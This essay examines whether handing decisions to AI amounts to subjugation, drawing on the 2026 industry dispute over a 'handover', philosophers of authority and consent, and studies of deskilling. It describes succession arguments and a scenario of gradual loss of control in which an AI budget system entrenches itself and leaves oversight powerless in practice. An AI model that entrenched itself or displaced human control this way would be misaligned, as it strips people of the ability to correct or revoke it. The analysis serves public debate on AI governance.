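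This change is now under way in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that hardly any human had understood any of the proofs, although Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, had certified some of them, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years, but she found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it.

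People had a larger part in a proof announced a month later. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial in many bits stays between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, at least one bit must have an appreciable influence on its value. If so, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one on most inputs by reading one influential bit after another until the remaining bits can hardly change the answer. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer readings than an ordinary computer.

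The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that the researcher David Turturean developed the system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The AI built on earlier work by human mathematicians, found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. Lean certified the proof. Human experts then worked through it and understood it, and four researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson said he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

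In Licklider's division of labour, people would frame the hypotheses and judge the results. Here people framed the hypothesis, but a program did much of the judging. Somebody still has to check that the statement Lean verified is the one mathematicians care about. The proof would have been correct without the experts who studied it afterwards. They presumably wanted to know why the conjecture was true. That is an excellent reason to do mathematics, but it resembles the reason people still play chess although computers play it better.

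By late November both OpenAI and Anthropic had proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) thought people might need years to understand the new solutions. If machines produce important proofs faster than people can study them, those who use the results will increasingly have to take them on trust.

Mathematicians may still be needed to decide what is worth proving. Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out. The evidence so far does not count against this. Many of the best-known results of that autumn answered questions that people had asked decades earlier, so they are little evidence of whether machines can ask good questions.

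*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar arrangement in much of the economy, in which people state what they want, machines do it, and a shrinking number of people vouch for the results. This arrangement is fragile because people learn to check work largely by doing it. If this is right, Licklider's interim may end sooner for those who check the work than for those who commission it. It has ended in competitive chess and seems to be ending for the hardest proofs. To tell whether it is ending for most jobs, we have to look at who is still getting hired.

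### The missing office jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take these figures from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

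They also caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, because higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The dates support this caution, since ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few firms could have replaced an office worker with it. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Another finding points more directly to AI. In industries where AI is widespread, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation back RAISE US. RAISE US is therefore not a disinterested observer, though it is hard to say which answer its backers would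 prefer.

Other evidence is mixed. *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* (Boesler) reports official figures for 18 occupations that government statisticians expected AI to affect. Employment in them fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing along with health care, the fall was 1.6%. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment, although real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, and by more among the lowest paid. Employers may therefore need these workers as much as before without having to offer them as much.

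The American economy has gained jobs since 2023, so it plainly still needs people, but that need may not decline gradually. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which firms can at first reduce their share of human workers little by little as AI improves. But there may come a point at which a firm gains nothing from employing anyone, even at the lowest wage people would accept, and then whole industries switch to AI at once. Unemployment would rise slowly and then jump. This is only a model, but it shows why a small shortfall in jobs today would be weak evidence of a small one later.

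### Those who welcome a successor

Some people expect displacement and do not mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants, since culture had already become more important than genes in making us what we are. He called the coming world "postbiological" and thought little had to be lost in the change, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also thought people might join the machines, and imagined a robot surgeon copying a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer. In *Robot* (1999) he proposed supporting everyone else by taxing automated companies and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He thought we should give our successors every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

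The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, gave an argument for succession in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can decide for it how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain the most resources and power.

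Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to technologically enhanced people. He sees this as a great step in the history of the universe, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that are designed. He thinks we can choose to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them. He would raise them as we should raise children, by giving them good values without dictating how they live.

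The fourth step is the weakest. Intelligence helps people get power, but physicists rarely rule countries, and the cleverest person in a company may work for somebody who inherited it. Even if succession were inevitable, it might still be bad, just as death is inevitable and we still think doctors should try to postpone it.

Moravec and Sutton could answer that a world of wiser and happier beings would be better than ours, whoever lived in it. But if a landlord evicts a family to make room for nicer tenants, the new tenants' virtues do nothing for the family. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls similarly objected that utilitarianism adds up gains and losses as though they all belonged to one person. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud warned that people may come to think it irresponsible to spend resources on a "legacy human" when the same resources could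 support perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. If the virtual beings felt nothing, giving them those resources might not benefit anyone.

A gentler succession would avoid much of this objection. If everyone now alive lived well to the end, and people chose to have fewer children, nobody would lose a home to the machines. Each generation already gives way to the next. But parents usually hope their children will carry on some of what they cared about, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do now would lose its point if we believed nobody would come after us. Moravec thinks machines could come after us. Whether that would satisfy people depends on how much the machines cared about the same things we do, and people could reasonably disagree about it.

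That disagreement matters because the decision would also affect people who did not welcome it. A roboticist who thinks that machines deserve the future may give up his own place in it, but he has no right to give up other people's.

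## Whether handing decisions to AI by choice is subjugation

People can give up their own decisions willingly. A patient who lets her surgeon decide where to cut isn't his subject, and a shopkeeper doesn't lose his independence when an accountant does his tax. Both have delegated, which means handing over a decision while keeping the power to review it and take it back. If a society handed decisions to AI on those terms, it would be odd to call the result subjugation just because the AI decided a great deal. But people sometimes agree to arrangements they can't get out of, and they may be unable in practice to use a formal power to take a decision back.

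### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He said people held this view because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball detests the idea. He published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes one person who does accept it as inevitable, an unnamed man who builds AI at a large company. He told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and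 that it was better than everyone dying.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a stronger claim about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. She wrote in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of its employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so we can't tell how many employees think this or how much authority they have in mind. According to Mills, supporters of the idea argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less, and that the same applies to anything else AI demonstrably does better. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued in public for human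 control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at two other companies had already spoken against a handover. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the New York Times on 18 November that giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he thought companies would have to guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of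 control, and take competitive pressure into account.

Amodei answered the Axios report the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed in full. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better or faster than democracy. He doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, nobody should sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

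None of the executives who spoke under their own names defended government by AI. They argued mostly about who else believed in it, and they all had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Amodei accused some of his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei on that point.

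In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz confirmed that Amodei's denial matched his public record, but argued that no AI company had worked out how to build superintelligence and stay in charge of it. He thought every alternative to a handover was worse, except not building superintelligence at all.

OpenAI came some way towards this on 30 November. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argued that even a perfectly aligned system might slip beyond human control, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. Altman called the limits a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.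 One detail is how to measure the gap in capability between AI and people. OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but a model could presumably predict text very well and still be bad at running anything.

### Governing a society and completing a task

Amodei thinks critics confuse AI governing a society, which he rejects, with AI completing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software from start to finish. His view of the second is mixed, because it will save many lives but has downsides. He would consider limits on using AI to build its own successors, and would slow some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also expects people to want to keep doing some things themselves even where AI does them better.

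This explains most of the remarks his critics quote against him. In February, Mills reports, he said it would be better to let AI take over where lives or safety are at stake. A person can consistently want AI to fly the air ambulance and want elected people to decide how many air ambulances there are. He has also said, Mills notes, that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

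But carrying out tasks can amount to governing. How much a self-driving car slows down near a school is part of driving, and in one car it hardly matters to anyone else. If every car in the country runs the same software, the setting works as a speed limit, chosen by a company without a vote in parliament. An AI system that transplants a liver is completing a task, but if it also chooses the patient, it is deciding whose life counts for more. Hospitals make this decision by rules that people have argued over for decades, and being better at surgery gives an AI no special claim to make it.

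The distinction also blurs when AI systems build other AI systems. Writing software is one of Amodei's examples of a task. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market launch that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. That figure only measures who wrote the code, and people may still have decided what to build. But choices made in code like this partly determine how a future model treats a billion users, and the fewer of those choices people review, the more the earlier model has decided. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models without meaningful human supervision, but he has not said how much would be enough.

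It may help to ask whose decision is being handed over. A woman who takes a driverless taxi gives up control of her own journey, but if a minister lets AI set the rate of income tax, the decision he gives up belongs to the taxpayers. This doesn't draw a sharp line either, since the taxi could hit a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. It does explain why better results aren't enough to justify AI government. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the same point against Amodei, arguing that any legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such powerful AI, and that nobody voted for it. Amodei told CBS in September that elected governments might jointly oversee the technology, but by then the companies had been building it for years.

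He may also go too far in saying that the argument against autocracy applies word for word. An autocrat is objectionable partly because his subjects can't remove him. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England, whose officials are unelected, the power to set interest rates. Few people call this autocracy, because ministers still set the inflation target and Parliament could take the power back. If voters could dismiss an AI as easily, its position would be closer to the Bank's than to an autocrat's.

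### When it makes sense to obey

The argument from self-driving cars resembles the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. On his account, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons he already has by following the first person's directives than by trying to work out for himself what to do.

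Suppose a skier wants to reach the valley alive, and the ski patrol closes a slope because of avalanche risk. If she is more likely to survive by obeying the patrol's closures than by judging the snow herself, the closures bind her. Raz added that she shouldn't weigh the closure against how safe the slope looks to her. The patrol has already considered the snow, so she would be counting it twice, and she would lose the benefit of the patrol's better judgment. She is still acting for her own ends when she obeys.

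If this is right, a person could obey an AI without being subjugated. Unlike Butler's stokers, who spent their lives tending engines, she would be using the AI's judgement to get what she had reason to want. When the advice is about snow, it seems to make no difference whether the adviser is a person.

Raz's theory supports much less than a general handover, though, because he held that authority varies with the person and the subject. A government may have authority on the safety of medicines over most people but not over an expert pharmacologist, and the ski patrol has no authority over whom the skier marries. He also held that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Marriage is plausibly one of them, and many people would say the same of how their country is run.

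We also need to know that the AI does better. We can count the skiers who die, but we have no similar measure for a tax system, because people who disagree about taxes usually disagree about what makes a tax system good. A libertarian and a socialist could examine the same ten years of results and reach opposite conclusions about whether the AI had helped them act on their reasons.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that even real expertise doesn't give anyone the standing to command. If my neighbour knows far more about pensions than I do, I would be foolish to ignore her, but she can't order me to save more and blame me for disobeying. Raz's defenders can reply that a government needs more than good judgement to claim a right to rule, and that his test was never meant to show that every expert has that right. The objection suggests that an AI's superior judgement is a reason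 to give it a large role as an adviser, but that giving it power needs some other justification.

### Freedom to give up freedom

If people knowingly vote to let AI govern them, it may seem that nobody can object on their behalf. The American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted the parallel conclusion for individuals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery.

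John Stuart Mill had argued the opposite in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought we should usually leave people alone because their voluntary choices show what they want and they are best placed to pursue it. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of that freedom in a single act, so the reason for respecting his other choices does not apply to this one. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

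This counts against a permanent and general handover to AI, however well informed the voters were, but not against most of what people now do with AI. Mill said that ordinary life constantly requires us to accept particular limits on our freedom, and someone who asks a chatbot to plan their meals can stop at any time. Some permanent choices, such as having children or undergoing surgery, also seem acceptable because people who make them can still choose almost everything else.

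Handing control of a society to AI is in one way worse than Mill's case of a person who sells himself into slavery, because that person binds only himself. A majority that gave AI permanent control would also bind the minority who voted against it and the children who could not vote. Nozick's view would not obviously permit that, since he thought people could give up only their own rights.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill also imagined a despot who always decided well, a man of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of a passive people. He thought that people with no say in public affairs would stop thinking about them and lose interest in anything beyond their private comforts. He could be wrong, since plenty of people follow football closely without any say in who plays. But fans argue about what the manager should have done because they think they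 could have worked it out themselves, and they might argue less if they couldn't understand the reasons for the manager's decisions.

In practice, people could lose control gradually, without a vote or anyone choosing to give it up, if each company lets AI decide a little more because its competitors have. Altman worries about this kind of accidental transfer. Consent would then justify very little, because people would have agreed only to the next small step each time.

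### Good decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish philosopher John Danaher gave a different reason to object to a handover, which applies even if people could reverse it. By "algocracy" he meant a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people make public decisions. He argued as follows:

1. Public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
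2. Relying on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Relying on them therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher granted that the algorithms may make better decisions. He drew on the philosopher David Estlund's criticism of rule by the wise, summed up as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund thought nobody may rule over others on grounds they could reasonably reject, and people can reasonably reject somebody's claim to know best. Danaher thought the claim was even easier to reject when people can't follow the reasoning behind it.

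The first step is the most open to doubt. Few citizens understand how their government sets interest rates, but some people outside the central bank understand it well enough to criticise the bank in public. Citizens can't know what a minister is thinking either, but she has to give reasons that her opponents can challenge. An AI system can also give reasons, but these may be plausible without describing how it reached its decision. If even experts could not tell whether they did, citizens would lose the scrutiny that experts and political opponents now provide on their behalf.

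A mathematician can accept a proof she doesn't understand if a program has checked each step. No program can check a government's decisions this way, because whether they are right depends partly on what the citizens care about, and the citizens have to say what that is.

Danaher considered two responses: resisting such systems, or adapting to them, for instance by helping people understand what the systems do. He was pessimistic about both, because resistance means giving up real benefits and people may never be able to keep up with the systems.

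Ball argues that people should stay in charge because they built civilisation, so the conversation remains a human one even if AI joins it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that this gives human rule no foundation in virtue or value. The objection seems fair, because building something does not always give one the right to run it, and most people alive built very little of civilisation. Ball could take a better argument from Estlund and Danaher, that people have to live under the decisions.

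### Meaningful human control

Nobody wants to approve every movement of a car, so it would be useful to know what being in charge of a machine requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that choose their own targets. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it in 2018, based on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Their definition has two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

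Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a town might install a gate that closes automatically when the river rises, to keep houses dry. The residents also care about the safety of people in boats. A gate that responds only to the water level would close even on a passing canoeist, so it tracks the first reason but not the second.

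Tracing means that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who designs or operates it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. An operator who presses "close" whenever a light comes on does not meet this condition if he has no idea what the gate might do. The engineer who set up the gate meets it if she understands the gate and answers for it, even though she is asleep when it closes.

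So control does not require a person to take part in each decision, and taking part may not be enough. The conditions also explain how a perfectly aligned system could be beyond control, as OpenAI worries. It would track people's reasons extremely well, but if nobody could understand it, it would not meet the tracing condition.

Neither condition determines which people are in control. A landlord's eviction software could track his reasons perfectly, and its decisions could trace back to him, while his tenants had no say at all. Meaningful human control guarantees that somebody is in charge of the machine, so it rules out subjugation by the machine but not by whoever is in charge.

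### A city lets AI set its budget

Suppose a city of 300,000 people has to pass a balanced budget every March. It buys an AI system that predicts what each department will need and how each cut will affect residents. Budgets made with it are better than the old ones by most people's standards, with fewer closed libraries and fewer emergency cuts in the autumn. The city could use the system in three ways.

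In the first case, the system advises. It proposes a budget, the finance officers check the figures, and the councillors debate, amend and vote on it. Amodei recommends something close to this, with AI helping citizens who make the decisions themselves. The councillors might get lazy and approve whatever the system proposes, but they could do that with a human adviser too.

In the second case, the council delegates. It sets the priorities, such as housing before roads, and passes a bylaw under which the system's budget takes effect unless the council rejects it within 30 days. The city keeps a dozen finance officers, who prepare a rival budget for two departments each year and can explain to residents why the system has cut the bus service. The council rejects the system's budget once, and the officers produce a less imaginative one in three weeks. Raz could accept this if the results are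 good. Mill would not object, because the council can change its mind. The officers' explanations partly meet Danaher's objection, and the system's decisions trace back to people who understand it. Nobody is subject to unchecked power, so nobody is dominated in Pettit's sense.

In the third, the bylaw is unchanged, but 15 years have passed and the officers have retired. Their rival budgets were worse than the system's every year, so their salaries looked like waste, and eventually a council short of money stopped replacing them. The system now renegotiates contracts every week and keeps the accounts in a format suited to its own use. The council may still reject the budget within 30 days, but it would have no alternative budget ready, and it has to pay the teachers on Friday.

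The power to revoke still exists in law but no longer in practice. The second and third cities might have the same bylaw, the same software and even the same budget, but they differ in what would happen if the council said no.

Raz's test can't detect the change, and the change may even make the test easier to pass. Suppose, artificially, that we could count good spending decisions, and that the officers used to get 80 in 100 right while the system got 85. Fifteen years later the system still gets 85, but anyone the city could find at short notice would get 30. The system's advantage has grown from 5 decisions to 55 only because the alternative has got worse, as with the translator who fell out of practice. Each year the council has a stronger reason to obey the system, partly because it obeyed in earlier years.

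Mill's argument fits the third city better, though not perfectly. He objected to a man giving up his freedom in one act, and none of the residents did that. But a series of savings that each looked sensible has left them nearly where such an act would have, at least where the budget is concerned.

The residents can't refuse the system's decisions, but they are subjugated only if someone can exploit that or if the budget serves ends that are not theirs. If a company owns the system, it can triple its fee or favour its own contractors, and the city will have to put up with it, much as Egypt put up with Pharaoh. Having that power over the residents is domination, even if the company never uses it. If the city owns the system, and the system has no will of its own and still follows the priorities the residents would choose, they are very vulnerable but nobody rules them. Their position would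 get worse if their priorities changed and the system kept following the old ones, because they would be paying for ends they had given up. It would get worse still if the city no longer needed their taxes, because it would have less reason to listen to their complaints.

The third city could recover by hiring finance officers from other cities, if those cities had kept theirs. If every city had bought the same system and let its officers go, there would be nobody to hire. The cheapest protection is to keep the second arrangement working, for instance by having the officers prepare the whole budget themselves one year in five. Winner's proposal to disconnect a technology for a time would serve the same purpose. Residents would get a slightly worse budget that year, and councillors would be tempted to skip the exercise whenever money was tight.

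By then many residents would be too young to have voted for the councillors who passed the bylaw, and their parents' consent does not cover them. They could consent by keeping the arrangement when they were able to end it, but in the third city they would never be able to end it.

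## What has been measured about skill, judgement and dependence

The city that lost its finance officers and the translator who fell out of practice are imaginary, but researchers have begun to measure whether the same thing happens to real people. They have mostly studied doctors, programmers and volunteers doing short tasks online, over periods from 15 minutes to a few years.

### People with AI, and the better of the two

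Whether AI helps depends on the comparison. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients, a program diagnoses 90, and the doctor using the program diagnoses 80. Researchers call the doctor's improvement augmentation. Synergy would require the doctor and program together to do better than either alone, and here the program does better alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error rates, so they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever of the person or the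 AI did better alone, by 0.23.

This average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same screen layout for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by copying its answers.

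In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the machine. If so, people add least where AI is strongest, and as AI improves, the number of tasks where they add little will grow, as happened to teams of people and computers in chess. Tasks where people made something, such as a text or an image, showed slight signs of synergy, but there were only 34 such results and the effect could have been due to chance.

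Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same group, found much the same pattern with far more data. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI by itself, so most of this research can't show whether the person was needed.

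*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors working through written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, in which two radiologists read every scan. They also had 44% less reading to do. The Swedish trial didn't test AI alone, so it shows that AI helped the radiologists but not that they did better than AI would have done alone.

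The design of the experiments may partly explain the poor synergy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found that most gave participants no chance to learn from their results. There was tentative evidence that synergy was higher when people found out whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This is plausible, because a persuasive explanation can mislead people who never find out that it was wrong. Experiments also rarely divide a task in advance so that the AI does only the parts it is better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three that did.

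Tong thinks the answer is a closer union, in which AI becomes part of the person's own thinking. The experiments don't test this. It might help a birdwatcher, who knows things the AI doesn't, but it is hard to see what the people judging hotel reviews would add.

### More code, and slightly more software

Short experiments cannot show what happens when a whole firm adopts AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month at the start of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

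Not all of that was due to AI. By comparing each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised output by about 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. The typical code change nearly doubled in size, so the developers were not just cutting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the company paid for as much as they wanted, so other firms should probably expect smaller gains.

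An increase in code changes also may not bring an equal increase in useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of AI tools saved 180% more batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions. New apps also appeared faster in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

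Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, decide what to release and launch it, and more code does little to replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra amounts of one are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. If A is the AI's output, H is human effort and the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a final output of

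Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling A raises Y to only 1.21, and even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26 unless people also did more. The example assumes equal weights, and the software that firms write for their own use, which Demirer and colleagues could not see, might behave differently. The calculation stops applying once AI can also do the reviewing and launching.

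On the whole, these results fit tool use better than Licklider's symbiosis. AI usually improves what people can do, but a person and an AI together outperform either alone mainly where the person was already better than the AI. Where the AI is better, the results point towards displacement, at least if accuracy is all that anyone wants from the work. The bottleneck in software is evidence against displacement for now, because firms still need people to finish what AI starts.

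These findings don't show who decides what a civilisation does. The volunteers who judged hotel reviews were serving a researcher's ends whether or not they used AI. We also can't add up the gains on separate tasks to find the gain to a society, since programmers produced far more code, but the public didn't use much more software as a result.

### Working without it

A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI does worse while using it, but she has not necessarily lost any skill. Sánchez reports that the accuracy of people reading scans fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and that even doctors trained in the weaknesses of AI followed its bad advice. The same doctors might have done well without the AI. If a doctor does worse on a day when the AI is off, she may have lost skill, or she may only have got out of the habit of looking hard. To show a lasting loss, researchers have to test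 her again after she has had time to get back into practice.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with the AI off. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

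A fall of six percentage points is large, but there are several reasons to doubt that AI caused it. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, which tends to happen by chance.

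The results for days when the AI was on give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have usually found that such AI raises detection. If the doctors had only lost some unaided skill, we might expect the AI to make up for it. It didn't, which suggests that something else, such as the patients or the workload, lowered detection on all days. But a doctor who had stopped searching carefully might do worse even with the AI's help.

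A trial run only in the second period could easily mislead. It would suggest that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but miss that the doctors' rate had been higher than both figures before AI was introduced. If AI did cause the fall, this is the same problem as the translator's.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies done in Norway by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

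| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group, so there was no sign that the doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill to it. The study had only 13 doctors, so it could have missed a small loss, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. But the experienced doctors' results are evidence against a loss as large as the one in Poland.

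*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at one centre through more than 4,700 examinations over three years. Their unaided detection did not get worse, and those who started with high rates improved. Okumura's team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for caution. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, because that study included none. Together, the three studies leave it doubtful that this kind of AI makes trained doctors worse.

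### Learning with a machine that answers

People who are still learning seem to be more at risk. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 available, ready with the answers, and the others had no help. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set everyone three more problems. The people who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

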